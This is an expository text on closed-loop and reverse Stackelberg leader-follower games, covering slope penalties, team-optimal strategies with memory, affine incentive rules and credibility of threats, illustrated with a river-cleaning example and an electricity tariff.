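As K grows, the leader's cost approaches zero but never reaches it, so there is no optimal rule. With a slope of −5, the leader does almost nothing, and the follower's cost is more than twice the 0.5 that each would have if neither cleaned at all. The follower still complies because, under the leader's rule, cleaning less would raise its cost even further. If the waste rises far enough above the planned path, the leader's removal rate becomes negative, which means the leader adds waste to the river. This can happen because the equations don't limit the actions.

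### Penalising the slope

Papavassilopoulos and Cruz suggested two ways to restrain the leader. One is to add a penalty on the slope to the leader's own cost, which they described as modelling a "self disciplined leader". If the penalty is half the integral of γw², the Hamiltonian has a definite minimum at

w = B₁yp₂/γ.

In the continuous river, when γ is large, the slope of the leader's rule is about −2t/(25γ). It is zero at the start, because y(0) = 0, and becomes steeper as y grows. As γ goes to infinity, the slope goes to zero and the leader's rule becomes the open-loop schedule.

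The penalty has to be in the leader's cost. If it were in the follower's cost instead, differentiating that cost with respect to the state would bring the second derivative of the leader's rule into the costate equation. The leader could then use a rule that is quadratic in the state to influence the follower through the rule's curvature as well as its value and slope. The leader's own cost would still penalize only its actions, so Papavassilopoulos and Cruz concluded that the leader would do better, while the effect on the follower was unclear.

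### Bounding the slope

The other way is to forbid slopes steeper than some K, which Papavassilopoulos and Cruz compared to a constitutional limit on a real leader. Bensoussan and colleagues worked this out for a linear-quadratic game with noise and a one-dimensional state. The leader's action along the path is u = −R₁⁻¹B₁p₁, the same formula as for a schedule, though the costates in it have changed. The slope is

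w = K if B₁yp₂ is positive, and w = −K if it is negative.

The leader therefore always uses the steepest rule allowed, except possibly where B₁yp₂ is zero, and reverses the slope when B₁yp₂ changes sign. In the continuous river, B₁yp₂ never changes sign after time 0, so the slope stays at −K.

The bound makes the Hamiltonian finite, but the answer depends heavily on K. In the table, raising K from 1 to 2 more than halves the leader's cost. The mathematics doesn't determine K, so a modeller has to take it from outside the model, for instance from a law or from the largest response a machine can produce.

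The switching also makes the equations nonlinear and can make their coefficients jump, so the usual existence theorems do not apply. Bensoussan and colleagues left open whether a solution exists for the noisy game, and in 2026 Lü and colleagues still described the question as largely unresolved.

### When the leader can almost get what it wants

In the continuous river example, the leader's cost did not include the follower's effort, so the leader wanted the follower to do as much as possible. Jungers and colleagues studied linear-quadratic games in which the leader's cost does include that effort. The leader then has a definite ideal, called the team solution, which is the pair of strategies it would choose if it controlled both players.

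They found that, under conditions on the costs and on the players' ability to influence the system, any optimum must have y = 0 throughout. They called such a leader "omnipotent" because it can choose its slope so that the follower's best reply is the action the leader wants. The leader can then decide which path to aim for without taking the follower's reaction into account.

The slope has no effect at the final instant, however. No time remains for the leader to react, so the follower simply weighs its own effort against its own final cost. With R₁₂ as the leader's weight on the follower's effort, the follower's last action matches the leader's ideal only if

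R₁₂⁻¹B₂ᵀS₁x(T) = R₂⁻¹B₂ᵀS₂x(T).

This restricts where the path may end, and therefore where it may start. Jungers and colleagues proved that an optimal rule exists only for starting states in a certain subspace. The dimension of this subspace is at least that of the full state space minus the number of components in the follower's action. The restriction disappears if neither player's objective depends on the final state.

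The same happens in the continuous river if the leader's cost counts the follower's squared effort double. The leader would like to clean at the rate 0.4 and have the follower clean at the rate 0.2, which would leave 0.4 of the waste and give the leader a cost of 0.2. But at time 1 the follower's rate always equals the waste that is left, so it would be 0.4 rather than 0.2. The leader can halve the follower's effort at earlier times by making its rule very steep just before the end, this time with a positive slope. The leader's cost gets closer to 0.2 as this last stretch gets shorter and steeper, but again no rule attains it. The best schedule gives a cost of 0.214.

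The leader can come as close as it likes to the missing optimum, but the rules that come closest have enormous slopes, so a small error in measuring the state would cause a large error in the leader's action. Penalising the slope also removes this difficulty. Jungers and colleagues found that a penalised game has a unique optimal path from any starting state if the game is short enough.

### Making the follower's value part of the state

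All these results assume that the leader's rule depends only on the current state. If the rule may depend on the whole past path of the state, its value and slope at the current state no longer describe it, and the maximum principle does not apply. For games with noise, *Closed-loop equilibria for Stackelberg games* instead returns to dynamic programming, with a larger state.

The paper's example has an output X that changes according to

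dX = (α + β)dt + σdW,

where α is the leader's effort, β is the follower's and W is random noise. Each player wants a high final output and pays for its own effort, at a rate of half a cost coefficient times the effort squared. Take both coefficients and the length of the game to be 1, and let the follower's effort lie between 0 and 2 and the leader's between −2 and 2.

With an open-loop strategy, the leader cannot influence the follower, and both make an effort of 1. The leader's expected payoff, measured from the starting output, is then 1.5. If the leader can adjust its effort in response to current output, with a slope of at most 1, its best rule is to make an effort of 1 plus the amount by which output exceeds the planned path. This gives the follower a reason to keep output high early on, so its effort becomes e^{1−t} or 2, whichever is smaller. The leader's payoff rises to about 2.11,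 compared with the 2.5 it would get if it could dictate the follower's effort.

The planned path in this rule includes the noise that has occurred, so the leader must observe the noise as well as the output. A leader who sees the entire past of both can calculate the follower's effort exactly and, in this example, enforce the ideal outcome of 2.5. *Closed-loop equilibria for Stackelberg games* objects that noise is usually a modelling device that nobody observes. In its solution, both players' strategies therefore depend only on the past path of the output.

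To solve this version, let Y be the payoff the follower can still expect, counting only future effort costs. Y takes over the costate's earlier role and lets the leader keep track of what it has promised.

1. The leader chooses a starting value for Y. At every moment it also chooses its own effort α and a number Z, which says how strongly Y responds to unexpected changes in output.
2. The follower chooses the β that maximises Zβ − ½β². Its effort is therefore Z, as long as Z lies between 0 and 2.
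3. Y then changes according to dY = ½β²dt + σZdW. The first term appears because effort costs that the follower has already paid drop out of its remaining payoff.
4. At the final time Y must equal X, because the final output is all that the follower has left to receive.

The last requirement is a stochastic target, a condition that must hold at the final time however the noise turns out. The leader now has an ordinary control problem with state (X, Y) and a constraint at the final time. A system of Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations characterises the solution. The same approach works when both players can affect the size of the noise.

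Even this simple example has no explicit formula for the leader's payoff, so *Closed-loop equilibria for Stackelberg games* computes it numerically. The payoff is higher than with an open-loop strategy and lower than the ideal. In the computed cases it is also higher than with the bounded-slope rule, at least when the leader's range of effort is large, but the order might be reversed for other parameters. The bounded-slope leader sees the noise and the path-dependent leader does not, so neither has strictly more information.

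## How can a leader with memory obtain the best outcome it could wish for?

Papavassilopoulos and Cruz found the leader's best rule by treating the follower's conditions for a best reply as part of the system to be controlled. Başar and Selbuz instead worked out what the leader would do if it controlled both players, then looked for a rule under which a self-interested follower would choose the same actions. Basar and Olsder (1980), in *Team-Optimal Closed-Loop Stackelberg Strategies in Hierarchical Control Problems*, describe this as an indirect method, which Başar and Selbuz had published a year earlier for games played in stages. The method requires the leader to remember at least one earlier state.

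### The team cost as a lower bound

Whatever rule the leader announces, its cost cannot fall below the lowest value it could reach by choosing both strategies itself:

leader's cost under any rule ≥ the minimum of J₁(γ₁, γ₂) over both γ₁ and γ₂.

The right-hand side is the cost of the team solution, which chooses both actions to minimise the leader's cost. It is easy to compute because this is an ordinary control problem. The bound may be far too optimistic, since it ignores the follower's aims. But if some rule reaches it, that rule must be optimal, and there is no need to work out how the follower would react to any other rule.

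In the two-step river, the team solution is u = v = 1/4 and the bound is 1/2. The affine rule with slope 1/2 reaches this bound, so no other rule can do better.

### Many rules for the same action

For a river that starts with x₁ units of waste, the team solution in feedback form is v = x₁/4 and u = x₂/3. If the leader simply announced u = x₂/3, the follower would remove 4/13 of the waste, as it does when the leader decides stage by stage. On the team path, however, x₂ is always ¾x₁. The leader can add any multiple of the difference between the two without changing what it does on that path:

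u = x₂/3 + P(x₂ − ¾x₁).

Each value of P gives another representation of the same strategy, meaning a rule that yields the same actions along the path but differs off it. P affects the follower's incentives because they depend on the slope of the rule in x₂, which is 1/3 + P. The follower removes exactly a quarter of the waste when that slope is 1/2, so P = 1/6, which gives the rule with memory found earlier, u = x₂/2 − x₁/8.

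Representations need not be smooth. The leader could remove 1/4 if x₂ is exactly 3/4 and otherwise dump one unit of waste into the river. A follower who deviates then incurs a cost of at least 2, compared with 5/16 if it complies. Staňková and De Schutter use a discontinuous rule of this kind in a game with the same structure. Such a rule solves the mathematical problem, but a gauge that misread x₂ by a thousandth would trigger the full punishment.

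### The one-step-memory rule

For a linear-quadratic game with many stages, the method has the same parts. Assume for now that only the leader acts at the last stage. The game has the dynamics x(k+1) = Ax(k) + B₁u(k) + B₂v(k) and the costs given earlier, with a positive weight in the leader's cost on every action of either player. The team solution is

u(k) = −L₁(k)x(k), v(k) = −L₂(k)x(k),

and along it the state moves by x(k+1) = F(k)x(k), with F = A − B₁L₁ − B₂L₂. The coefficients come from a single controller's backward recursion. If x(k)ᵀM₁(k)x(k) is the leader's remaining cost on the team path, then at each stage

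R₁₁L₁(k) = B₁ᵀM₁(k+1)F(k), R₁₂L₂(k) = B₂ᵀM₁(k+1)F(k),

starting from M₁(N) = S₁.

The leader now announces, from the second stage on,

u(k) = −L₁(k)x(k) + P(k)[x(k) − F(k−1)x(k−1)].

The bracket is the difference between the actual state at stage k and the state that should have followed from the previous one. It is zero as long as both players keep to the team solution. The matrix P(k) determines how the leader reacts to a nonzero difference.

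To choose P(k), the leader needs to know what the follower has to gain or lose. Two more matrices record this. The first, M₂(k), gives the follower's remaining cost x(k)ᵀM₂(k)x(k) on the team path:

M₂(k) = Q₂ + L₁ᵀR₂₁L₁ + L₂ᵀR₂₂L₂ + FᵀM₂(k+1)F, with M₂(N) = S₂.

The second, Λ(k), measures how the follower's remaining cost changes if the leader's action at stage k shifts slightly. Up to a factor of two, Λ(k)x(k) is the gradient of that cost:

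Λ(k) = B₁ᵀM₂(k+1)F(k) − R₂₁L₁(k) + B₁ᵀP(k+1)ᵀΛ(k+1)F(k), with Λ(N) = 0.

The last term is there because a shift in the leader's action also creates a surprise at the next stage, to which the leader will react again. The follower's team action at stage k−1 is its best reply if

B₂ᵀP(k)ᵀΛ(k)F(k−1) = R₂₂L₂(k−1) − B₂ᵀM₂(k)F(k−1).

The right-hand side is the follower's incentive to deviate when the leader uses its plain team rule. If it were zero, P(k) could be zero too. The left-hand side is the change in incentives from the leader's reaction to a surprise, and P(k) must make the two sides equal. Because the leader's rule is linear and the follower's cost is strictly convex in its own actions, this first-order condition guarantees a best reply.

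The condition can be solved backwards from the last stage, where Λ doesn't depend on any later P and the equation for P is therefore linear. Its solution determines Λ one stage earlier, which gives another linear equation, and so on back to the first stage. In the river example, M₂ is 4/9 when the leader acts and Λ is −2/3, so the condition becomes P/2 = 1/12, which again gives P = 1/6.

The condition in this form must hold for every possible starting state with one set of matrices, which is demanding when the state has several components. If the leader knows the starting state, the two sides of the condition need to agree only when multiplied by the state on that particular path. Suitable P(k) then exist if, at each stage where they are needed, the leader's next action still affects the follower's cost to first order, so that Λ(k)x(k) is not zero, and different actions of the follower always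 lead to different states. Zheng and colleagues call the corresponding general requirements enforceability and detectability.

Later researchers have mostly used this approach for linear-quadratic games. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) notes that the known solutions with memory rely on the team strategy, and that closed-loop solutions are harder to derive in general. In *Closed-Loop Stackelberg Strategy for Linear-Quadratic Leader-Follower Game*, Li, Xu and Zhang (2022) instead applied a constrained maximum principle and obtained a linear rule with one-step memory from Riccati equations.

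### A numerical example

Başar and Selbuz illustrated their method with a scalar state that changes by x(n+1) = x(n) + u(n) + v(n), where the leader chooses u and the follower chooses v. The leader tries to minimize the sum of x² + 2u² + v² over all stages, and the follower tries to minimize the sum of x² + u² + 3v². Each sum also includes the square of the final state. Both players want the state near zero, but the follower puts three times as much weight on v² as the leader does.

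In a long game the coefficients settle down within about ten stages, counting back from the end. The team solution is u = −0.228714x(n) and v = −0.457427x(n), which shrinks the state to 0.313859 of its previous value at each stage. The matrix condition gives P = 2.193725, so the leader announces

u(n) = 1.965011x(n) − 0.688521x(n−1),

and the follower's best reply is v(n) = −0.457427x(n), exactly its part of the team solution. The leader's total cost is about 1.457 times the square of the starting state and the follower's about 1.864 times.

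The first coefficient seems to push x away from zero, although the leader wants x near zero. The two terms nearly cancel on the team path, leaving −0.228714x(n), but they don't off the path. Suppose the state is 1 and the follower does nothing for one stage. The state falls to 0.771 instead of 0.314, and at the next stage the leader adds 0.827 to it, whereas on the path it would have subtracted 0.072. The follower then faces a state of about 1.6 before its own action. Avoiding this makes it worthwhile for the follower to work so hard.

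If the follower slips once and then goes back to v = −0.457427x(n), the leader's response to each surprise creates a new one 2.19 times as large. A slip of 0.01 grows into a surprise of about 0.5 after five stages. A follower who has slipped would do better to abandon its usual rule and act to reduce the leader's reactions. The pair of strategies is optimal only while the state stays on the path, and even a small disturbance would take it off.

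The leader's coefficient on the current state is several times larger still at the last stage, when the leader has only one action left with which to respond to the follower.

### Punishing once and starting again

Since many representations reach the same cost, the leader can choose one that behaves better after a mistake. Tolwinski proposed such a solution in 1981, and Staňková and De Schutter cite it as a forerunner of their own approach. The leader compares the state it observes with the one it asked for. If the follower has not complied, the leader carries out a threat one stage later, and the strategies then adapt to the new state. The construction covers multistage linear-quadratic games in which the leader can influence the follower's cost and that cost is strictly convex in the follower's action.

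Zheng and colleagues describe the same aim more generally. A leader with memory can achieve the lowest cost and still have enough freedom to meet other design requirements. A sensible one is that punishment lasts only two or three stages. The team bound does not determine which rule to choose, so the choice requires another criterion, such as sensitivity to errors in the model.

If the one-step condition has no solution, the leader may still be able to enforce the team solution with a rule that uses states from two or more stages back. A leader who acts less often than the follower, say once every four periods, will probably have to remember at least four periods to enforce it.

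### Why the result is also a Nash equilibrium

At the team solution of the river example, the follower cannot gain by changing its strategy, because v = 1/4 is its best reply to the announced rule. The leader cannot gain either, because its cost is already the lowest that any pair of strategies could produce. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium as well as a Stackelberg solution. The same argument holds in any game where the leader reaches its team cost.

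The leader's announcement still matters, because the river has many Nash equilibria. For any slope p, suppose the leader's rule has that slope and prescribes a third of x₂ on the path it produces, which is the leader's best action once the follower has moved. The follower's best reply is then

v = 2(1 − p)/(5 − 2p),

and the two strategies are in equilibrium. A slope of 0 gives v = 2/5 and costs the leader 0.56. A slope of 1/3 gives the stage-by-stage outcome with a cost of 0.509, and a slope of 1/2 gives the team outcome. If the players chose simultaneously, nothing in the definition of Nash equilibrium would single out one of these slopes. A leader who announces its rule first picks the equilibrium it likes best.

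Başar found this multiplicity in 1974, in a two-stage linear-quadratic game in which one player acts twice and can remember the first state. The game has uncountably many Nash equilibria, many of them nonlinear. In some, the player with memory drives its own cost towards zero at the other's expense. He called the finding "a serious threat to the validity of the existing results" in game theory. In the 2026 lecture he described the same non-uniqueness as a blessing for leader-follower games, because it lets the leader choose among representations. Random disturbances that can push the state anywhere remove the extra Nash equilibria, because two rules that agree on only one path then produce different actions.

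Reaching the team cost also removes the time inconsistency that the leader had under a fixed schedule, at least on the planned path. When x₂ = 3/4, a leader who recomputed its best action would get x₂/3 = 1/4, which is what it had promised. Off the path, the leader would want to break its promise. At x₂ = 1, the rule prescribes a removal of 3/8, but the leader would prefer 1/3. The follower must therefore believe that the leader would follow the rule even when doing so is against the leader's interest.

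### When the follower acts last

The assumption that only the leader acts at the last stage matters because the leader influences the follower through what it will do after the follower acts. If the follower also acted at the last stage, the leader would have no later action with which to influence that choice.

Suppose both players act in the last step of the river example, after the follower has removed v. The leader removes u according to its rule, and in the same step the follower, who knows the rule and can see x₂, removes a further amount w. This leaves x₃ = x₂ − u − w. The follower's cost is x₃² + v² + w², and the leader's is x₃² + 2u² + 2v² + 2w². If the leader controlled all three removals, it would set each to 1/5 and its cost would be 0.4.

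It cannot have that. Once x₂ is known the follower also knows u, and it chooses w to minimise (x₂ − u − w)² + w². Whatever the shape of the rule, it removes half of what the leader leaves, so w = (x₂ − u)/2. Substituting this into both costs gives a new game without w:

- leader's cost: ¾(x₂ − u)² + 2u² + 2v²
- follower's cost: ½(x₂ − u)² + v²

In the new game the leader again acts last, and the indirect method applies. Its team solution is u = v = 3/14 with a cost of 3/7, or about 0.429. The follower's best reply to a rule with slope p satisfies v = (1 − p)(x₂ − u)/2, so a slope of 1/4 enforces the team solution. The leader announces

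u = 3/14 + ¼(x₂ − 11/14).

The attainable bound is 0.429 rather than 0.4 because the leader can no longer reward or punish one action.

The same substitution works for the general linear-quadratic game. The follower's last action is

v(N−1) = −(R₂₂ + B₂ᵀS₂B₂)⁻¹B₂ᵀS₂[Ax(N−1) + B₁u(N−1)],

which doesn't depend on how the leader arrived at u(N−1). One inserts it into both costs and solves the team problem that results. In the numerical example above, this changes the leader's coefficients near the end, but further back they converge to the same values as before. In a long game it hardly matters who acts last.

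The follower's action at the end does matter for the Nash property. In the modified river, the follower removes w = 2/7 at the end. If the leader could take that action as fixed, it would reduce its own removal from 3/14 to 1/6. As leader, it removes more because it knows that w will respond to the action its rule prescribes. Staňková and De Schutter likewise found that no Stackelberg solution of their second example, where the follower also acts at the end, is a Nash equilibrium.

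### Where the method fails

How steep the leader's rule has to be depends on how far the two players disagree. Go back to the two-step river and let the leader's weight on the follower's effort be b instead of 2. The leader wants v = x₃/b, and the follower chooses v = (1 − p)x₃, so the slope must be

p = 1 − 1/b.

The team cost is 2b/(3b + 2).

| Leader's weight b | Slope p | Follower removes v | Leader removes u | Leader's cost | Follower's cost |
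|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.395 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.320 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.571 | 0.143 | 0.286 | 0.408 |
| 0.1 | −9 | 0.870 | 0.043 | 0.087 | 0.764 |

When b is above 1, the leader wants the follower to work less than it would against a fixed schedule, and promises to clean up part of any extra waste. At b = 1, both players weigh the follower's effort against the remaining waste in the same way, and a fixed schedule is enough. When b is below 1, the leader instead threatens to clean less if more waste arrives, and this threat grows without limit as b approaches zero.

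At b = 0 the leader would like the follower to remove everything, which would reduce the leader's cost to zero. No rule with a finite slope achieves this, because x₃ is zero at the ideal outcome and the follower's cost is therefore flat in the leader's action u. A slope of −8 still brings the leader's cost down to about 0.01. Zheng and colleagues state the general condition for a leader that can observe the follower's action, when the follower's cost is strictly convex and differentiable. A linear rule with a constant term can then enforce a desired pair of actions if the gradient of the follower's cost with respect to the leader's action is not zero at that pair.

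The gradient condition concerns smooth rules. Under the same convexity assumption, Zheng and colleagues also prove that some rule, possibly a discontinuous one, can enforce any desired pair. For the river with b = 0, even a continuous rule will do. Let the leader choose

u = x₂ − √(2x₂) when x₂ is positive, and u = 0 otherwise.

If the follower leaves x₂ of the waste, its cost is 1 + x₂², so it leaves none. The rule reaches the bound of zero because its slope is infinite at x₂ = 0. If the follower leaves one hundredth of the waste, the leader adds 0.13. Whether the bound is attained therefore depends on which rules the leader may use. Similarly, Staňková and De Schutter report that their second example has no continuously differentiable solution when the leader puts no weight on the follower's effort.

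To avoid this difficulty, which also arose in the continuous river, the general method assumes that the leader's cost puts a positive weight on all the follower's actions.

The leader can also fail because it doesn't see enough. If a plant can clean in two ways that affect the river equally, the state shows only the total. The plant will choose the mixture that is cheapest for itself, and no rule based on the state can make it choose another.

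No simple test covers all these cases. The condition on P(k) involves Λ(k), which depends on the P matrices already chosen for later stages, so in general one has to carry out the recursion to find out whether it works. A failure does not prove that the bound is unattainable, because a different choice at a later stage, or a longer memory, may succeed.

### Continuous time

In continuous time there is no previous stage to compare with. Basar and Olsder let the leader remember the starting state instead. From it the leader can calculate the team path x̄(t), and it announces

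u(t) = −L₁(t)x(t) + P(t)[x(t) − x̄(t)].

The dynamics are ẋ = Ax + B₁u + B₂v. The team solution has L₁ = R₁₁⁻¹B₁ᵀM₁ and L₂ = R₁₂⁻¹B₂ᵀM₁, where M₁ solves the Riccati equation of a single controller who chooses both actions. As before, F = A − B₁L₁ − B₂L₂. On the team path the follower's costate is a matrix M₂(t) times the state, and

−Ṁ₂ = FᵀM₂ + M₂F + Q₂ + L₁ᵀR₂₁L₁ + L₂ᵀR₂₂L₂ + Pᵀ(B₁ᵀM₂ − R₂₁L₁), with M₂(T) = S₂.

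The last term contains the leader's threat. The bracket in it measures how the follower's cost responds to the leader's action, like Λ in the staged game. The follower keeps to the team solution if, at every moment,

B₂ᵀM₂ = R₂₂L₂.

The leader has to find a P(t) for which the solution of the differential equation satisfies this constraint at all times. At the final time, P has no influence because the follower's final cost fixes M₂(T), so the constraint becomes a condition on the costs alone, similar to the one that Jungers and colleagues found for memoryless rules. The leader cannot avoid this condition by remembering x(0). According to Basar and Olsder, in a game with a one-dimensional state, either a linear rule of this kind enforces the team solution, or the leader has rules whose costs come arbitrarily close to the team cost without reaching it.

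Over an infinite horizon with constant coefficients, the derivative drops out, leaving algebraic matrix equations. For ẋ = u + v with the running costs of the numerical example, the team solution has L₁ = 0.408 and L₂ = 0.816, and the equations give P = 1.388. The leader announces u = −0.408x + 1.388(x − x̄), and the follower replies with v = −0.816x.

Basar and Olsder's example has a state with two components and one action for each player. The equations for P reduce to a cubic with three real roots. Each root gives the leader a different optimal rule, but the follower's reply is the same in all three cases.

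Under a rule that refers only to x(0), the leader compares the present state with a plan made at the start, however long ago that was. Basar and Olsder therefore also consider a leader with a running memory y(t), which accumulates information about the state by ẏ = Cy + Dx. The leader reacts both to x − x̄ and to the difference between y and its planned value. The constraint is easier to satisfy because the leader can now choose C, D and another gain matrix as well as P. In 1979, Papavassilopoulos and Cruz allowed a wider class of rules, in which the leader may weight past states in any way. Their sufficient conditions are integro-differential equations, which Basar and Olsder judged difficult to handle even when the state is a single number.

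### Several followers

The method extends to a central controller with several followers, each minimising its own cost. Başar and Selbuz assumed that the followers play a Nash equilibrium among themselves. The leader solves the team problem for its own cost over everyone's actions and announces the same one-step-memory rule as before. Each follower now has its own Λ and matrix condition, and the same P(k) must satisfy all of these conditions.

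This limits what the leader can do with few instruments. Suppose two plants on the river each have a cost of x₃² plus the square of their own removal, while the leader puts a weight of 2 on the first plant's squared removal and 4 on the second's. The leader would like the first plant to remove twice as much as the second. But each plant's best reply is (1 − p)x₃, so both remove the same amount whatever the slope. The leader would need a second instrument that affects the plants differently, such as a fine on one of them. In general, the leader needs at least as many control variables as all the followers have together. Even that many may not be enough, because instruments that act on the followers in the same way add nothing.

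The followers' memory has to be restricted too, so Başar and Selbuz let them react only to the current state. If the followers could also use past states, they could represent the same strategy in many ways, and the equilibrium among them would no longer be unique. The solution also assumes that every follower sees the whole state, including the parts that belong to other followers. A plant that observes only its own stretch of the river can carry out its part of the team solution only if that part requires no other information.

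## Is the leader's power a matter of incentives and threats?

In the two-step river, the leader gets its ideal outcome by announcing how it will respond to the waste it finds. Several control theorists independently found rules of this kind around 1980. Ho and colleagues described the methods used as "somewhat specialized and magical" and traced the results to the reversed information structure, in which the leader announces its rule first but acts after the follower.

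In a multistage game, both players may act at every stage, but the leader can still respond to the follower's earlier actions. If the leader knows x(k−1), u(k−1) and x(k), it can usually calculate the follower's action v(k−1) from the dynamics and react to it at stage k. Ho and colleagues therefore concentrated on single-stage games.

### Three steps to an incentive

The crudest approach would be to threaten the follower with severe punishment unless it does as it is told. Ho and colleagues objected that carrying out the threat may hurt the leader too, in which case the follower may not believe it. They looked for a milder rule in three steps:

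1. Find the team solution, with actions uᵗ and vᵗ.
2. Let the leader announce u = uᵗ + A(v − vᵗ), and work out the follower's best reply for each A.
3. Choose A so that this best reply is vᵗ.

If a suitable A exists, the problem is linearly incentive-controllable. A is a number or a matrix, and it may depend on other things the leader knows. In the two-step river example, A = −½ gives the affine rule found earlier.

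Their first example uses payoffs, which the players maximise. Two independent random quantities, s and z, both average zero. The follower sees z, while the leader sees s, z and the follower's action v. The payoffs are the expected values of

- leader: −½u² + uv − v² + su + zv
- follower: −2v² + (s + z)v + hu − v

The number h measures how much the follower gains from each unit of the leader's action. The team solution is v = z and u = v + s, so the leader announces

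u = v + s + A(v − z).

The follower's best reply then satisfies 4v = z − 1 + h(1 + A). For this to give v = z, the leader needs

A = (1 − h)/h + (3/h)z.

These coefficients exist unless h = 0. In that case, the leader's action does not affect the follower, so the leader cannot reward or punish it.

A small h is enough in theory, but the smaller h is, the more the leader loses by carrying out the incentive when the follower misses the target. When z = 1 and s = 0, the leader's payoff under the team solution is 0.5. If h = 1, then A = 3, and a follower who misses the target by 0.1 causes the leader to shift its action by 0.3 from the one it would now prefer, which lowers the leader's payoff by 0.045. If h = 0.1, then A = 39, and the same miss lowers the leader's payoff by about 7.6.

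### An electricity tariff

Ho and colleagues also applied the method to electricity pricing. The utility is the leader and announces a tariff r(q) that turns consumption q into a bill. The customer still acts first, by using electricity, and the utility then charges according to the tariff.

The customer would use q̂ units if electricity were free. Its payoff from using q units is its satisfaction, ½a[q̂² − (q̂ − q)²], minus the bill. Generating q units costs the utility ½cq². The utility can generate at most q̄ units, and a regulator limits its profit to kq. The utility would therefore like to sell q̄ units and collect kq̄ + ½cq̄².

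The customer keeps using electricity until another unit is worth no more than its price, which happens when a(q̂ − q) = r′(q). So the tariff needs the right total at q̄ and the right slope there. A unit price and a fixed charge can supply both:

r(q) = pq + F, with p = a(q̂ − q̄) and F = kq̄ + ½cq̄² − pq̄.

With a = 1, q̂ = 10, q̄ = 8, c = 0.5 and k = 1, the unit price is 2 and the fixed charge is 8. The customer uses 8 units and pays 24, and the utility earns 8. If the utility could announce only a unit price, its best choice would be 2.80, and it would sell 7.2 units and earn 7.2.

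Other tariffs work too, including declining block rates, under which later units cost less than earlier ones and which originally interested Ho and colleagues. But with falling prices the slope condition may hold at several levels of consumption, so the utility has to check that the customer prefers q̄ to the others.

### Why a straight line often suffices

Zheng and Basar (1982), in *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*, explained geometrically why such simple rules work so often. We can plot the follower's action v against the leader's action u and mark every pair at which the follower's cost is no higher than at the pair the leader wants. In the two-step river, these pairs fill an ellipse, with the desired pair on its edge. The leader's rule is a curve through the desired pair, and the follower can choose any point on it. The follower will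 choose the desired pair if the rest of the curve lies outside the ellipse.

The tangent to the ellipse at u = v = ¼ does this. Its slope is −½, which gives the same affine rule as before.

The same construction works with several actions if the follower's cost is strictly convex and differentiable. Write gᵤ and gᵥ for the gradients of that cost with respect to the two players' actions at the desired pair (uᵈ, vᵈ). The leader can announce

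u = uᵈ − Q(v − vᵈ), with Q = gᵤgᵥᵀ/(gᵤᵀgᵤ).

This again requires gᵤ to be nonzero. In the river example with b = 0, where the leader puts no weight on the follower's effort, gᵤ is zero and the tangent is vertical, so it cannot be a rule. Every other straight line through the desired pair enters the ellipse.

Researchers now call these games reverse or inverse Stackelberg games, because the leader announces a function of the follower's action. *Optimal affine leader functions in reverse Stackelberg games* (Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, 2016) shows that these games are at least strongly NP-hard in general, so an efficient method for all of them is unlikely to exist. They are this hard because they include the ordinary Stackelberg game, in which the leader's function ignores the follower's action. The usual shortcut is the indirect method, which starts from the desired pair of leader and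 follower actions.

Groot and colleagues also allow the follower's cost to have kinks or be nonconvex. They take the convex hull of the marked set, which is the smallest convex set that contains it. Suppose the desired pair is an exposed point of the hull, meaning that some plane touches the hull only there. An affine rule then exists exactly when the hull has a normal at that point with a nonzero component in the direction of the leader's actions. If the leader has several actions, an affine rule may work even when the desired pair lies inside the hull, since a line in three dimensions can pass through gaps too narrow for a plane.

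Often many affine rules enforce the same pair. Groot, De Schutter and Hellendoorn, in *A Full Characterization of the Set of Optimal Affine Solutions*, describe the whole set, so the leader can look for one that is less sensitive to deviations or respects limits on its actions. *Static multilevel reverse Stackelberg games* (2022) extends affine rules to hierarchies in which middle-level players follow one player and lead another.

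Limits on the leader's actions also reduce what it can enforce. Chang and Luh, in *Derivation of Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Single-Stage Stackelberg Games*, analyse this using the "inducible region", the set of outcomes that the leader can bring about with some rule. Take the river with b = 0 and suppose that the leader can't add waste. Its harshest response is then to clean nothing. If the follower expected that response, it would remove half the waste at a cost of ½, so it will never accept an outcome that costs it more. The leader does best by making the follower remove about 0.68 of the waste, which costs the leader about 0.07, compared with 0.222 under a fixed schedule and zero if it could threaten to add waste.

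In games over time, the leader can respond only to what has already happened. Zheng and colleagues give an affine rule that respects this. Let φ(i) be the gradient of the follower's cost with respect to the leader's action at stage i, and ψ(k) the gradient with respect to the follower's action at stage k, both at the desired outcome. The leader announces

u(i) = uᵈ(i) − φ(i) · the sum over k < i of ψ(k)ᵀ[v(k) − vᵈ(k)]/Φ(k+1),

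where Φ(k+1) is the sum of φ(j)ᵀφ(j) over all stages j after k. The leader spreads its response to a deviation over all the remaining stages and reacts most strongly where it affects the follower most. The rule exists if the leader still has some influence after every stage at which ψ(k) is nonzero. Spreading the response also makes it cheaper. With two equally effective stages left, each response can be half as large, and if the leader's loss grows with the square of each response, the total loss is halved.

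### Would the leader keep its word?

The affine rule prescribes the removal the leader would later prefer only on the planned path. If the follower in the two-step river removes 0.3 instead of ¼, so that x₂ = 0.7, the rule prescribes a removal of 0.225, but the leader would now prefer x₂/3, or 0.233. The leader keeps to 0.225 only because its announcement is assumed to be binding.

The table compares this case with two other rules from the previous section. Under the first, the leader dumps a unit of waste into the river after any deviation. The second is the affine rule, with slope −9, for a leader who puts a weight of only b = 0.1 on the follower's effort. Under this second rule, the follower should remove 0.87 but removes 0.8.

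| Rule and state after the deviation | Rule prescribes | Leader would prefer | Leader's remaining cost if it keeps its word | Leader's remaining cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine, b = 2, x₂ = 0.7 | 0.225 | 0.233 | 0.3269 | 0.3267 |
| Dumping, b = 2, x₂ = 0.7 | −1 | 0.233 | 4.89 | 0.327 |
| Affine, b = 0.1, x₂ = 0.2 | −0.583 | 0.067 | 1.29 | 0.027 |

Affine rules are not always mild. Carrying out the announced rule adds almost nothing to the leader's remaining cost in the first case, but it multiplies that cost by 15 and 48 in the other two.

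The leader gains most from being believed in the last case, where the follower also has most reason to doubt the threat. At b = 0.1, the leader's total cost is 0.087 if the follower believes the threat and 0.329 if the follower expects the leader to do whatever suits it afterwards. At b = 2, the corresponding costs are 0.5 and 0.509.

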